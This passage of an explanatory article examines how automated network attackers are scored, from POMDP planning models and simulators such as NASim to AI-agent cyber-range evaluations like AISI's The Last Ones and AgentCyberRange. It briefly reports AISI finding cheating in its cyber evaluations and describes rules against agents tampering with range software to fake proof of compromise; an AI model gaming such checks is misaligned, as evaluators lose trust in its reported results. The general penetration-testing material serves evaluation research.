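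The same analysis found that some agents identified the right attack but mistyped the command, an error the POMDP does not model. If A fails because of a typing mistake, the failure is no evidence that the protection is on. B's chance stays at 20%, and the agent would be right to correct the command and run A again. A grader therefore has to find out why an exploit failed before marking the next attempt as a wasteful repeat.

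### Solving the model for a whole network

The model quickly becomes too large to solve. In the simplest tests in the 2011 paper, each machine had three possible conditions, far fewer than a real machine has. Eight machines still gave 3⁸ + 1 = 6,562 states, and the solver ran out of memory while reading the file.

In 2012 Sarraute and colleagues dealt with this by breaking the network into pieces. Their method has four levels:

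1. It splits the network wherever one subnetwork is the only way through to another part. Starting from the far end, it adds the value of whatever lies behind that subnetwork to the reward for breaking into it.
2. Where several routes lead to a valuable subnetwork, it evaluates each route separately and keeps the best.
3. Within a subnetwork, it chooses which machine to attack first.
4. For each single machine, it solves a POMDP.

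The first level gives a machine with no valuable data a value of its own if it lets an attacker reach something else. The payroll firm's web server is such a machine. In the 2012 test network, only two machines carried rewards, one worth 9,000 and the other 5,000, and an attacker could take over dozens of other machines and earn nothing.

The researchers based this network on one that Core Security used for its own testing. Each port scan or exploit subtracted 10 from the reward, and identifying an operating system subtracted 50. On networks small enough for the full model, they estimated the quality of each policy from 2,000 simulated attacks. The decomposition method earned 1.96% less reward than the full model on average and 14.1% less in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the method always finished in under 37 seconds.

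The two results come from networks of very different sizes. Nobody could measure the loss at 100 machines because the full model could not be solved at that size. Among the small networks, the average loss rose from about zero with one machine to 4.37% with six, so the overall average of 1.96% probably understates the loss on a large network. Sarraute and colleagues had not yet compared their method with the scan-first planner that Core Security was selling, and called that comparison an important open question.

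Their main doubt was about the initial belief, which they computed by assuming that the last test had revealed every configuration perfectly and that each machine had since received updates at random, independently of the others. They called this update model reasonable but "still not realistic", and named it as the main weakness of the test scenario. In the 2011 paper they had already noted that machines on one network are not really independent, since the configuration of some is evidence about the rest. Hoffmann wrote in 2015 that the question of how to obtain the initial belief was "still wide open".

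A grader who judges actions by their expected value has the same problem. In the two-exploit example, B is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 10%. If the true chance after A's failure were 12% instead of 5%, stopping would be a mistake. An evaluator who built the range knows its actual configuration, but can't tell from that alone what an outsider should have believed about it.

### An attacker who forgets what a failure means

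Because POMDPs are hard to specify and solve, Speicher et al. and others have used a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the attacker always knows the current state but is uncertain about the results of her actions. The model leaves out the hidden configuration and assigns each exploit a fixed probability of success. Hoffmann notes that these probabilities are fairly easy to obtain because Core Security already kept statistics on how often each exploit works.

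Under this simplification, the attacker can't learn about the target. Hoffmann describes the MDP attacker as "waiting for the right outcome". Suppose exploit A has a 20% chance of success in the MDP. The attacker then has an 89% chance of getting in within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 20. She needs five attempts on average, so repeating A until it works appears to be worth 100 − 50 = 50. On a real machine with the protection on, A would fail every time.

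His remedy is to allow each exploit only once on each target. This stops the repetition, but the attacker still learns nothing about one exploit from the result of another. After A fails, B keeps its 20% chance in the MDP and still looks worth +10. In the MDP, trying A and then B has a 36% chance of success and a value of 18, whereas in the POMDP the figures are 24% and 6. A grader who took the MDP as the standard would mark an attacker down for stopping after A fails, even though stopping is the right decision in the POMDP.

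### Possible or impossible, with no probabilities

In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (2018), Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues kept the configuration hidden, as in a POMDP, but removed the machine values and probabilities. They argued that people find it very hard to put a value on each machine and that nobody knows how to get reliable probabilities for the initial belief. In their model, a configuration is either possible or impossible. A plan is a tree that branches at each observation, so the attacker can still mix scans with exploits and respond to what she finds.

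This model needs no penalty for giving up, because the attacker may stop only when none of the configurations still possible would let her reach the goal. This changes the answer in the two-exploit example. After A fails, B might still work, so the attacker has to try B, even if its chance of working were one in a million. The rule suits an administrator who wants to know everything an attacker could achieve, but it is less suitable for judging whether a particular attacker used her effort well.

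Shmaryahu and colleagues compared their contingent planner with a POMDP solver on six networks of two or three machines, sampled from scans of a real organisation. On the five networks that the POMDP solver could handle, the contingent plans earned between 7% and 20% less reward than the POMDP solver's. On the largest of the five, the POMDP solver took 3,349 seconds and the contingent planner took 0.19. The POMDP solver failed on the sixth network, while the contingent planner also produced plans for the full networks of two organisations, with 35 and 95 machines.

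The lost reward reflects both the dropped probabilities and the planner's rule for choosing its next action, which ignored costs. The researchers also had to invent the rewards used in the comparison, such as 1,000 for reaching the goal, and considered them the weakest part of their modelling.

### A defender who changes the network

All the models so far assume that the network's configuration stays the same unless the attacker changes it. *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) adds a defender but reduces the defender's behaviour to a single number, the decay factor d. At each step, every property of the network that the attacker isn't currently working on has a probability d of changing, so what the attacker has learned goes out of date. The chance that the defender leaves a given property alone for ten steps is about 60% if d is 0.05 and about 11% if d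 is 0.2.

Against a defender like this, a second scan can be worth running, and an exploit that failed earlier may now succeed. Schwartz and colleagues tested the idea in two small simulations, one with a single machine and one with two, and ran each attacker 1,000 times against each defender. One attacker knew d in advance and another learned it during the attack. Both did much better than the ordinary POMDP attacker against a defender who acted at random. In the two-machine simulation, they also did much better against a defender who followed a planned strategy, and reached the goal in every run.

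The value of d mattered most when it was too high. At about 0.5 and above, the attacker expected the network to change so fast that it wasted many actions repeating earlier ones. In the one-machine simulation, with d at 0.7 or more, it sometimes repeated the same few actions until the run ended, even though none of them could work on that machine.

Whether a repeated action is wasted depends partly on whether the range has active defenders. Without defenders, nobody else changes the configuration, so an agent that rescans a machine it has already examined gains nothing unless it has changed something itself or lost its notes. If the evaluators add active defenders, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did, some rescanning is sensible. To count wasted actions, a grader needs to know how often the defenders actually changed the network.

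The decay factor covers only part of what a defender does, because the modeled defender alters settings at random and doesn't pursue the attacker. Sarraute and colleagues had already pointed out that the problem becomes a two-player game if an administrator responds to an attack with specific countermeasures. Schwartz and colleagues agree that a game would be the more complete model, but good strategies for such games are even harder to compute than POMDP policies.

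### Lowest expected cost or best chance within a budget

A planner also needs an objective for the attacker. Hoffmann compares two main options for an attacker with a fixed goal. In the first, the attacker minimises the expected cost of reaching the goal. Since some networks can't be broken into, the attacker must be allowed to give up, and the modeller has to set a cost for giving up. In the second, the attacker maximises the probability of reaching the goal within a fixed budget. Hoffmann thinks the second is more natural, because different budgets can represent different kinds of attacker. He also doubts that expected cost is what security teams most want to know.

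The two options can lead to different first moves. Suppose an attacker has two exploits for the goal machine and can use each once. Exploit A costs 10 and works half the time. Exploit B costs 40 and works 90% of the time, whether or not A has failed. Giving up costs 100.

| | Cheap exploit first | Expensive exploit first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 35 | 46 |
| Chance of success with a budget of 40 | 50% | 90% |
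| Chance of success with a budget of 50 | 95% | 95% |

An attacker who minimises expected cost tries the lower-cost exploit first. With a budget of 40, that is a bad choice because if this exploit fails, the remaining 30 is not enough for the higher-cost one. With a budget of 50, she can try both, and the order no longer affects her chance of success.

The first option is also sensitive to the cost assigned to giving up. After the lower-cost exploit fails, the higher-cost one is worth trying only if giving up costs more than about 44. The attacker should therefore stop if the modeller sets this cost at 30, but continue if it is 100. Hoffmann objects that this cost is as hard to set as the value of a machine.

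Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, turned the second option into a definite calculation. Each state includes the budget that remains. A state in which the attacker has reached the goal within budget has a value of 1, and a state in which she can afford no further action has a value of 0. For every other state s,

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

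where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. V(s) is then the best achievable chance of success from that state. The best action can change as the money runs down, so a grader who uses this standard has to know how much of the budget was left at each decision.

Steinmetz and colleagues also consider whether the chance of success exceeds a chosen limit, which takes less computation to answer. For example, a company might want to know whether an attacker has more than a 1% chance of reaching its customer data. The planner can stop once it has shown that the probability is above or below the limit, without finding the exact value.

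The best methods for the full calculation solved 63 of 90 budget-limited penetration-testing problems, with 30 minutes allowed for each. The problems had 10 to 24 machines and an equal number of exploits, whereas the complete POMDP from 2012 had handled only six machines and ten exploits. But the 90 problems were MDPs, so the attacker in them couldn't learn from one failed exploit that another would fail too.

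When an evaluator runs an AI agent many times under a fixed token limit and reports how often it finished, the result is closest to Hoffmann's second option. It estimates this agent's chance of reaching the goal within that budget, which may be well below the best chance any attacker could have had. The estimate also depends on the budget. In the example above, the attacker who starts with the exploit that uses less of the budget succeeds 50% of the time with a budget of 40 and 95% of the time with a budget of 50, using the same exploits in the same order.

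## Checking a score where the best possible play is known

The designer of a simulator can often work out how well a perfect attacker could do in it, but nobody knows this for certain for a range of running machines. A simulator stores the network as a list of facts, such as which machine runs which service, and applies the rules of a planning model to each action, without running any of the network's software. Researchers use simulators mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes thousands of practice attacks and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Scorers can also use simulators to test the measures themselves, because they can compare an agent's result with the known best result.

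### A network stored as a table

Schwartz built the Network Attack Simulator, now called NASim, for his 2018 thesis. It describes an attack in three parts:

- The state is what the agent knows. It records whether the agent has compromised each machine, whether it can reach it, and whether each service there is present, absent or unknown.
- An action is either a scan, which correctly lists the services on one machine, or an exploit against one service on one machine.
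- The reward follows the same formula as in the POMDP, but with a single cost for each action.

With 16 machines and five services, the service entries alone allow 3⁸⁰ states, or about 10³⁸, which is far too many to list, so the agents had to learn from practice. In Schwartz's speed tests, the simulator ran at least 17,000 actions per second on a laptop, while between two virtual machines a scan took about a quarter of a second and an exploit took three to five seconds.

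### Share solved and best reward

Schwartz tested three learning methods on three networks of 16 machines. The "standard" network followed the layout that Sarraute and colleagues had used, and the other two represented a company with one site and a company with several. On each network, two sensitive machines each added 10 to the reward, and every action subtracted 1. The agents knew the network's layout from the start. They had to compromise at least three machines to get both sensitive ones, so the best possible reward was 20 − 3 = 17.

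Each agent trained for two minutes on a network and then attacked the same network 30 times, with up to 500 actions per run. All three learning methods estimated the long-run reward of each action. Two stored the estimates in a lookup table. One of these explored by sometimes acting at random, and the other by favouring actions it had rarely tried. The third used a neural network. Schwartz also ran an agent that chose every action at random. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent took both sensitive machines, followed by its highest reward in any run.

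| Network | Random agent | Table, random exploration | Table, rarely tried actions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40%, −98 | 100%, 16 | 97%, 16 | 100%, 16 |
| Single-site | 97%, −49 | 90%, 16 | 97%, 17 | 100%, 17 |
| Multi-site | 53%, −177 | 100%, 15 | 97%, 15 | 100%, 16 |

On the single-site network, the share of runs solved is almost useless as a measure of skill. The random agent did as well as one trained agent and better than another, but its best run took 69 actions (20 − 69 = −49), while the trained agents' best runs took three or four. The limit of 500 actions was so generous on this easy network that an agent could succeed by acting at random. Without the random agent for comparison, a reader might have taken 97% for a good result. NASim's release notes, *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* (2020), list scripts for running random agents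 on its other scenarios.

A different weakness of the best reward is that it ignores failures. On the standard network, the agent that favoured rarely tried actions had a best reward of 16 but failed one run in 30. A failed run uses up all 500 actions, so even if the other 29 runs had each earned 16, its average reward would have been about −1. The neural network agent had the same best reward, but it never failed and its rewards varied little, so its average must have been much higher.

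### What the best possible score assumes

The maximum reward of 17 assumes that the attacker already knows which exploit works on each machine and that every exploit works the first time. An attacker without this knowledge who happens to pick the right three machines, but scans each one before attacking it, can earn at most 14. If each exploit works only four times in five, she also needs an average of 3.75 attempts instead of three, which lowers her expected reward to 13.25. This is 3.75 below the maximum, even though she has made no mistakes.

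A fairer standard would be the best policy for an attacker with the same information as the agent, but solving a full POMDP to find that policy is feasible only for very small networks. On larger networks, the only maximum available is usually the score of a fully informed attacker, so the agent's shortfall reflects missing information and bad luck as well as bad play.

Schwartz's agents could score 17 because they had already attacked the same network thousands of times. A run that scores 17 uses three exploits and no scans, so the agent must have learned in training what each machine was running. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a study of automated defenders, uses the term "singleton testing" for training and testing on the same problem. Such a test can show that a policy is optimal for that problem, but not how well it performs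 when the problem changes.

Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) had already criticised this practice in *NASimEmu* and found it to be common. A real attacker starts with little information about the network, so they argued that researchers should score agents on networks the agents had not trained on.

### Networks the agent has not seen

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* measured how much difference this makes. Its simulator, StochNASim, creates a new network of five to eight machines for every run, with two sensitive machines worth 100 each. The agent sees only the result of its latest action and has to remember earlier ones. Agents trained for comparison on four fixed networks scored an average of 195 on those networks but failed badly on 100 new ones. Agents trained on constantly changing networks scored 167 on both their training networks and the new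 ones.

An evaluator who tested both kinds of agent only on their training networks would have preferred the wrong one. The score of 195 is close to the 200 that the sensitive machines are worth, but the agents could reach it by memorising which action to take after each observation. Memorising did not help them on a network with different observations.

*NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on new networks of 16, 26 and 40 machines. Its generator creates a network at random and then repairs it so that every subnetwork has a machine the agent can break into and every sensitive machine has the flaws needed for full control. This guarantees that each network can be solved. NASimEmu's networks have no such guarantee, so an agent may fail to reach a sensitive machine that no attacker could have reached. One of NASimEmu's scenario types has no sensitive machines at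 all, and the best play is to stop as soon as the agent recognises the scenario type.

The guarantee also lets Simon and colleagues divide each training reward by the most an agent could earn on that network. They estimate this maximum from the number of sensitive machines and the value of each, minus the reward lost in reaching it. Without this step, an agent would earn more on a network with six sensitive machines than on one with two, even if it played no better.

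Simon and colleagues report the share of test networks solved. Two learning methods did about equally well on networks of 16 and 26 machines. On networks of 40 machines, after a billion practice actions, one method solved about 37% and the other about 15%. Someone who compared them only on the smaller networks would have missed this difference. Simon and colleagues consider both results at 40 machines too low to count as a meaningful policy. Every network had a solution, so impossible networks can't explain the failures.

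The researchers also varied how densely the subnetworks were connected. At 26 and 40 machines, agents trained on sparse networks had the best average results across all densities, including densities higher than any they had trained on. The method of choosing training networks also mattered. Among agents with memory that trained on the densest 26-machine networks, those given randomly drawn networks solved about 19% of the test networks. Agents trained with any of three methods that kept returning to the networks they had most to learn from solved more than 90%. These tests changed only the connections between subnetworks, so they do not show how the agents would handle other changes, such as a different mix of vulnerabilities.

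### Equal scores from different attacks

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the share solved leaves out efficiency, stealth and the quality of the attack path. Total reward includes efficiency, but very different runs can get the same total. Suppose a simulator uses Schwartz's values, which add 10 for each sensitive machine taken and subtract 1 for each action, and lets an agent stop at any time. A quick agent that takes one sensitive machine in two actions and stops gets 10 − 2 = 8. A slow agent that takes both in 12 actions gets 20 − 12 = 8, the same reward, although only the slow agent reached the goal. Also reporting whether each run reached the goal, as Schwartz did, distinguishes the two.

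Similar action counts can also hide different strategies. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* compared five versions of one learning method, which differed mainly in how they remembered past observations. Three finished in 15 to 20 actions on average. One of these, built on a transformer, had learned to skip scanning and try one exploit after another. Another, which kept a running record of everything it had found, scanned first and then chose the matching exploit. The researchers discovered this difference only when they examined the sequences of actions.

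A calculation shows why the action counts were so similar. StochNASim has two operating systems and two services, which make four possible exploits. Suppose exactly one exploit works on a given machine. A scan costs 1 and an exploit costs 3.

| | Tries exploits in turn | Scans system and services first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of actions | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average cost | 7.5 | 5 |
| Average cost if an exploit cost 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

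Guessing takes fewer actions but incurs a larger total penalty. If exploits and scans carried the same penalty, guessing would be better on both measures. Simon and colleagues use the same 3-to-1 exploit-to-scan ratio in NASimJax, and say they do so to discourage agents from skipping the scans. A high reward in either simulator therefore partly reflects the designers' view of how an attacker should behave. Schwartz gave scans and exploits the same penalty, so the same agents might rank differently under his settings.

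### What the simulator leaves out

A designer can calculate the best possible result only by fixing in advance everything an attacker can do. According to NASim's documentation page *Understanding Scenarios*, a scenario generally lists only the services and processes for which the tester has an exploit, so an agent can't discover a new vulnerability. The list of possible actions can be very short. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator as having three attacker actions: connecting to a machine, exploiting it locally and exploiting it remotely.

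The menu can also leave out whole kinds of attack. In NASimEmu, an agent has no way to store and use passwords it finds. The payroll attack depended on such a password, so it could not take place in NASimEmu.

Observations in these simulators are much clearer than on a real machine. After each action in StochNASim, the agent learns whether the action succeeded and, if not, whether the cause was a connection, permission or undefined error. An AI agent on a range has to work this out from the command's output, if there is any. NASimJax also helps its agents by blocking attacks on machines they have not yet discovered, and it leaves out detection, defenders and data theft.

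### Simulator-trained agents on emulated machines

Janisch and colleagues built NASimEmu partly to test whether a simulated attack would work on running software. It pairs a simulator based on Schwartz's with an emulator, which is a network of virtual machines with real operating systems and services. When the agent chooses an action, the emulator translates it into a command for Metasploit, a standard penetration-testing tool, and converts the output to the simulator's format.

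Janisch and colleagues trained an agent in the simulator and then ran it on an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The agent broke into the first machine, used it to reach others behind the firewall, and recovered the sensitive data from one of them within 17 steps. The researchers conclude that the simulator is realistic, which seems too strong given a single demonstration on a type of network the agent had trained on and an emulator with only five exploitable services. The run shows that an agent can carry out the simulator's actions on real software, but it does not show that a score in the simulator predicts a score outside it.

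The researchers noticed two differences: network connections were sometimes unreliable, and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. The agent had no memory, and a failure left its observation unchanged, so it usually repeated the failed action without diagnosing the problem. These repeats let it recover on the emulated machines, although a grader who strictly applied the POMDP of Sarraute and colleagues would have marked them as wasted.

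Scores don't carry over reliably even from one simulator to another. Standard scenarios may allow consistent comparisons between agents within *NetSecGame*, as Stratosphere IPS says in promoting the simulator. But Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) warn in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* that comparisons across simulators often reflect each simulator's assumptions instead of the quality of the policy. They trained an agent in a simulator called CyberWheel, where it won 99.1% of its runs. They then translated its observations and actions so that it could play in NetSecGame without retraining, and it won 47.4%. A random agent won 0.2%, so the trained agent had learned something general, but its CyberWheel score was a poor guide to how it would do in another simulator.

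When researchers moved an agent from another simulator to CyberBattleSim using translation alone, it won 0% of its runs because the same entry in the observation meant different things in the two simulators. After they added a neural network that made the observations statistically similar, the agent won all 20 runs. The score of zero therefore came from how the researchers had connected the agent to the simulator, not from a lack of attacking ability.

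Saika and colleagues also compared their agents with one running on emulated machines, but only by the mix of action types each used. On a measure where 0 means an identical mix, the transferred agents differed from the emulator's agent by about 0.09 and the untransferred agent by 0.11. This is weak evidence that the agents would succeed on emulated machines, since two attackers can scan and exploit in the same proportions while only one gets in. The researchers leave full emulation tests to future work, and list mismatched exploit versions, delayed feedback and unpredictable services as obstacles that simulators omit.

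One response is to train agents on running machines from the start. In *PenGym* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), agents carry out real scans and exploits on an emulated network. The researchers think such environments could replace complex logical models of networks, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Towards a Safe Society 5.0*.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that realistic machines are not enough, because the gap between simulation and reality lies in both the virtual network and the modelling of the task, including what the agent may do and what earns a reward. PenGym makes the network more realistic, but its agents still choose from discovery and exploitation actions that the designers supply.

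## Recording progress on a running network

A simulator records everything an agent has gained, but a running network does not. The evaluator has to compute a score from the log of commands and replies and whatever the agent left on the machines. Most published evaluations use one of two methods. On The Last Ones, AISI counts the scored steps that each run completes along a reference path. AgentCyberRange, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, counts the machines and vulnerabilities for which an agent can prove success.

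### Counting steps along a planned attack

AISI says experts built its ranges around sequential attack chains, each of which starts with the attacker already having access to the network. The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take 20 human hours, which averages about 38 minutes per step. A second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

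In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, with a mean of 22 steps, and had failed to finish Cooling Tower. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Both versions are called Mythos Preview, so comparing published scores requires checking which one AISI tested.

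The best reason to count steps is that the count shows progress before any model can finish the attack. A government needs this kind of measure if it wants warning before a model can take over a network. AISI plots the mean number of steps against the tokens used. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, flattens early, while the curves of the newest models climb steeply past a million tokens. Lines across the chart mark milestones in the attack, the ninth of which is full network takeover, so a reader can see roughly which phase each model reached.

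### What a mean of 22 steps leaves out

Suppose a run can attempt each step only after completing the one before. Let pⱼ be the chance that a run which has completed the first j − 1 steps also completes step j within the budget. The expected number of steps is then

p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃ + … + p₁p₂⋯p₃₂

and the chance of finishing is the last term alone. Very different sets of chances give a mean of about 22:

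| Chance of passing each step | Mean steps | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 69% at step 1, certain afterwards | 22 | 69% |
| 97.6% at every step | 22 | 46% |
| 30% at step 19, certain elsewhere | 22 | 30% |
| Certain up to step 22, impossible at step 23 | 22 | 0% |

The third row fits AISI's April results, in which three runs finished and the other seven averaged about 18 steps. Many other patterns also fit, since the seven unfinished runs could each have stopped at a different step. AISI's chart narrows the possibilities a little because it also shows the lowest and highest number of steps at each token budget.

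The first step's chance appears in all 32 terms and the last step's in only one, so an obstacle near the start lowers the mean much more than an equally hard one near the end. A small change in ability can also change the mean a lot. In the third row, a model that passed step 19 six times in ten instead of three, with no change at the other 31 steps, would average 26 steps instead of 22. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did finish six runs in ten, but the finishing rate alone doesn't show whether it improved at one step or at many.

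A single finished run can also change how two models compare. In July 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that in a joint test with AISI the Chinese model Kimi K3 "reached step 17" on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten. If the average covers the same ten attempts, the finished run counted for 32 steps and the other nine averaged about 15. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 without finishing any attempts. Kimi K3 therefore has the higher mean, but its typical run probably got no further than Opus 4.6's.

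One hard step can stop a range from testing what its designers intended. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary IT, so a low step count would have measured little beyond its performance on those sections. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

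Steps also differ in how much work they take. Imagine a range based on the payroll test, with six scored steps and an estimate of the hours that a skilled tester would need for each:

1. Identify the old contact-form program: 1 hour.
2. Take control of the web server: 6 hours.
3. Find the administrator's password: 2 hours.
4. Get into the file server: 1 hour.
5. Find the login for the payroll database: 4 hours.
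6. Read the payroll records: 1 hour.

Each step earns a sixth of the score, although the second takes six times as long as the fourth. A run that stops after the first step scores 17% for 7% of the work, while one that stops after the second scores 33% for 47% of the work.

Weighting the steps by human time would solve only part of this problem. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. In May, AISI also excluded its ranges from its time-horizon estimates because it had only two ranges.

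If a path has shortcuts, a grader also has to say whether the score is the number of steps completed or the furthest step reached. In a strict chain the two are the same. TechInformed describes the steps of The Last Ones as checkpoints in a "largely" sequential path, so a run may be able to complete some of them out of order. Suppose that, on the payroll range, an agent takes the web server and finds the database login there, without finding the administrator's password or entering the file server. It has completed three steps, but the furthest it has reached is the fifth. AISI's April post gives the average number of steps completed, while CAISI gives the average step reached.

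A grader also has to establish that each step really happened. In its April and May posts, AISI doesn't explain what proof it requires for a step on The Last Ones. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A published step count is therefore more convincing if the evaluators explain how they checked the runs.

### Counting machines and vulnerabilities with proof

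AgentCyberRange, released in June 2026, gives credit only for evidence that the agent has broken into something, not for intermediate steps. In the first of its two parts, agents look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were undisclosed when the researchers found them, and the researchers planted the other 36. In the second part, agents receive the address of an entry point to one of eight simulated company networks and try to take over as many machines as they can. The networks have 156 machines between them, but 113 are decoys with no part in the planned attacks.

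To prove that it has taken a machine, the agent must write a file with a specified name to a specified location on that machine. If the task requires full control, the file must be in a folder that only the administrator account can write to. A separate verifier program checks for the file at intervals and counts the machine as taken once the file appears. The agent's instructions also forbid placing the file by tampering with the software that runs the range. AgentCyberRange uses this proof to score whole runs, while AEGIS used a similar one to test single exploits.

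Once the verifier has detected the file, the machine counts even if the agent later loses access to it. The score rests on the same assumption as the simplified attack graphs of 2002, that attackers keep everything they gain. Some networks restart machines during the run to test whether agents can keep their access, but losing it affects the score only if it stops the agent from going further.

For a web vulnerability, the agent has to submit a short program or script that reproduces the attack. The verifier checks whether it has a definite effect, such as reading a random string that the researchers put in the application's database. It then compares the web address involved with the one on the researchers' list, because the effect alone wouldn't show which flaw the agent had used if the application had two of the same type. As a result, a valid flaw missing from the list adds nothing to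 the main score.

Another rule prevents double counting. A flaw that lets an agent run commands on a server usually also lets it read and delete files there, but the agent is allowed to report only the ability to run commands.

### Thirteen machines out of how many?

Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model with a harness. They ran every task three times, and the table gives the averages for runs without hints.

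| System | Web vulnerabilities | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

These results are from mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved a much better defended network, so the table is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

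GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% represents an average of 13 machines taken. The percentage is not a share of all 156 machines, because it leaves out the decoys and covers only machines that belong to a planned attack chain. Liu and colleagues list 43 of these, but 13 out of 43 is 30.2%, and 14 out of 43 is 32.6%. A denominator of 41 fits the published figure, and it also fits the other systems' results for single attempts, such as 12.2% (5 out of 41) and 19.5% (8 out of 41). Liu and colleagues do not explain why the other two machines are missing. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, but anyone comparing a new result with these should use the same denominator.

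The published rates also show that the researchers pooled all 41 machines from the eight networks, because only then do the rates match whole numbers of machines. Each machine therefore adds about 2.4 points to the score, whichever network it is on. A note in the paper describes the rates as averages over the networks, which could be read to mean that each network counts equally. Under that method, one machine would add 4.2 points on the smallest network, which has three machines on its attack chain, and 2.1 points on a network with six.

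A success rate depends on which runs are counted as well as which machines. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues left these trials out of its rates. That makes sense if the score is meant to measure what the model can do, but if it is meant to measure what an attacker could get the released product to do, each refusal should count as a failure, which would lower the rate.

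### What the proof misses

The verifier counts only finished break-ins, so the score moves in large jumps. Most of the networks have five or six machines on the attack chain, so each machine adds nearly a fifth of the score on its network. Kimi 2.6 averaged between two and three machines in total across all eight networks, so it took none on most of them. Its score on those networks is zero whether it nearly broke into the first machine or never found it.

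Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may undercount partial progress. In their example, the planned attack on a network goes through a company wiki. Agents broke into the machine that runs the wiki but failed to search it properly for the passwords that would have led them to the next system. An agent that found the passwords and then ran out of time would have earned the same credit. A reference path could include finding the passwords as a scored step to distinguish these two cases.

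Like scored steps, proven vulnerabilities are not all equal. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the web vulnerabilities two interactions (such as following a link or submitting a form) away from the application's starting address, but only 11% of those six away. The applications also carry very different weights. One blogging program has 16 of the 110 vulnerabilities, so an agent that found all 16 would score as much as one that found every vulnerability in the online shop PrestaShop, the forum program phpBB and two other applications combined.

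An average over eight networks also hides some of the same things as a mean of 22 steps. A total of thirteen machines could be two complete networks of six and one machine elsewhere, or one or two machines on each of the eight. An agent with the first result could carry out a whole attack on some networks, while an agent with the second would reliably get in and then stop. Liu and colleagues plot each network separately, and their plots show that the best agents took nearly every machine on some networks but got no further than the entry point on others.

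Counting machines makes the meaning of each unit of the score clear. For every machine in GPT-5.5's total, the verifier found a file that the agent could write only by gaining access to that machine. Mythos Preview's 22 steps, by contrast, could include some that take an hour and others that take a minute. Designers also have to use less judgement when counting machines, because they decide which machines belong to the attack but not how finely to divide it.

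### Dependencies and costs

To see how these counts relate to the attack-graph measures, suppose an agent takes the web server in each of three runs on the payroll range. In the first run, it gets no further. In the second, it also finds the administrator's password. In the third, it also takes over two staff laptops that give it no further access.

| | Web server only | Web server and password | Web server and two laptops |
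|---|---|---|---|
| Scored steps completed, out of 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Machines taken | 1 | 1 | 3 if laptops count, otherwise 1 |
| Hops left to the payroll database | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hours of work left | 8 | 6 | 8 |

If the score counts every machine the agent takes over, the third run ranks first, even though the laptops brought the agent no closer to the payroll records. AgentCyberRange largely avoids this error by leaving decoys out of the score. All three runs then tie, because finding a password doesn't involve taking over a machine. Counting steps puts the second run ahead. Measuring the work left does too, and also shows that the password saved two hours out of eight.

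The measures differ in what they keep of the graph:

| Measure | Keeps dependencies between steps | Keeps cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored steps completed | Along the planned path only | No |
| Machines or vulnerabilities with proof | No | No |
| Hops left to the goal | Yes | No |
| Cost left to the goal | Yes | Yes |
| Total reward, as in a POMDP | No | Yes |

The weighted distance left to the goal retains the most information, but it requires a graph with a believable weight on every edge. That is probably one reason evaluators prefer simpler counts.

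Both evaluations report an agent's score and, separately, the resources it has used. AISI plots steps against tokens. Liu and colleagues give average times and a "cost" that appears to be in millions of tokens. On the company networks, GPT-5.5 took twice the share of machines that Opus 4.7 did while using slightly fewer tokens, about 37 million per run compared with about 40 million.

Neither score deducts points when an agent is detected, which Sarraute and colleagues penalised separately. Agents on AgentCyberRange repeatedly set off honeypots, traps that alert defenders, and lost no credit for it. They also took many actions against machines with no exploitable weakness, which Liu and colleagues attribute to poor prioritisation. Some of that effort may have been unavoidable, since 72% of the machines were decoys and an agent without hints has to examine a machine before ruling it out.

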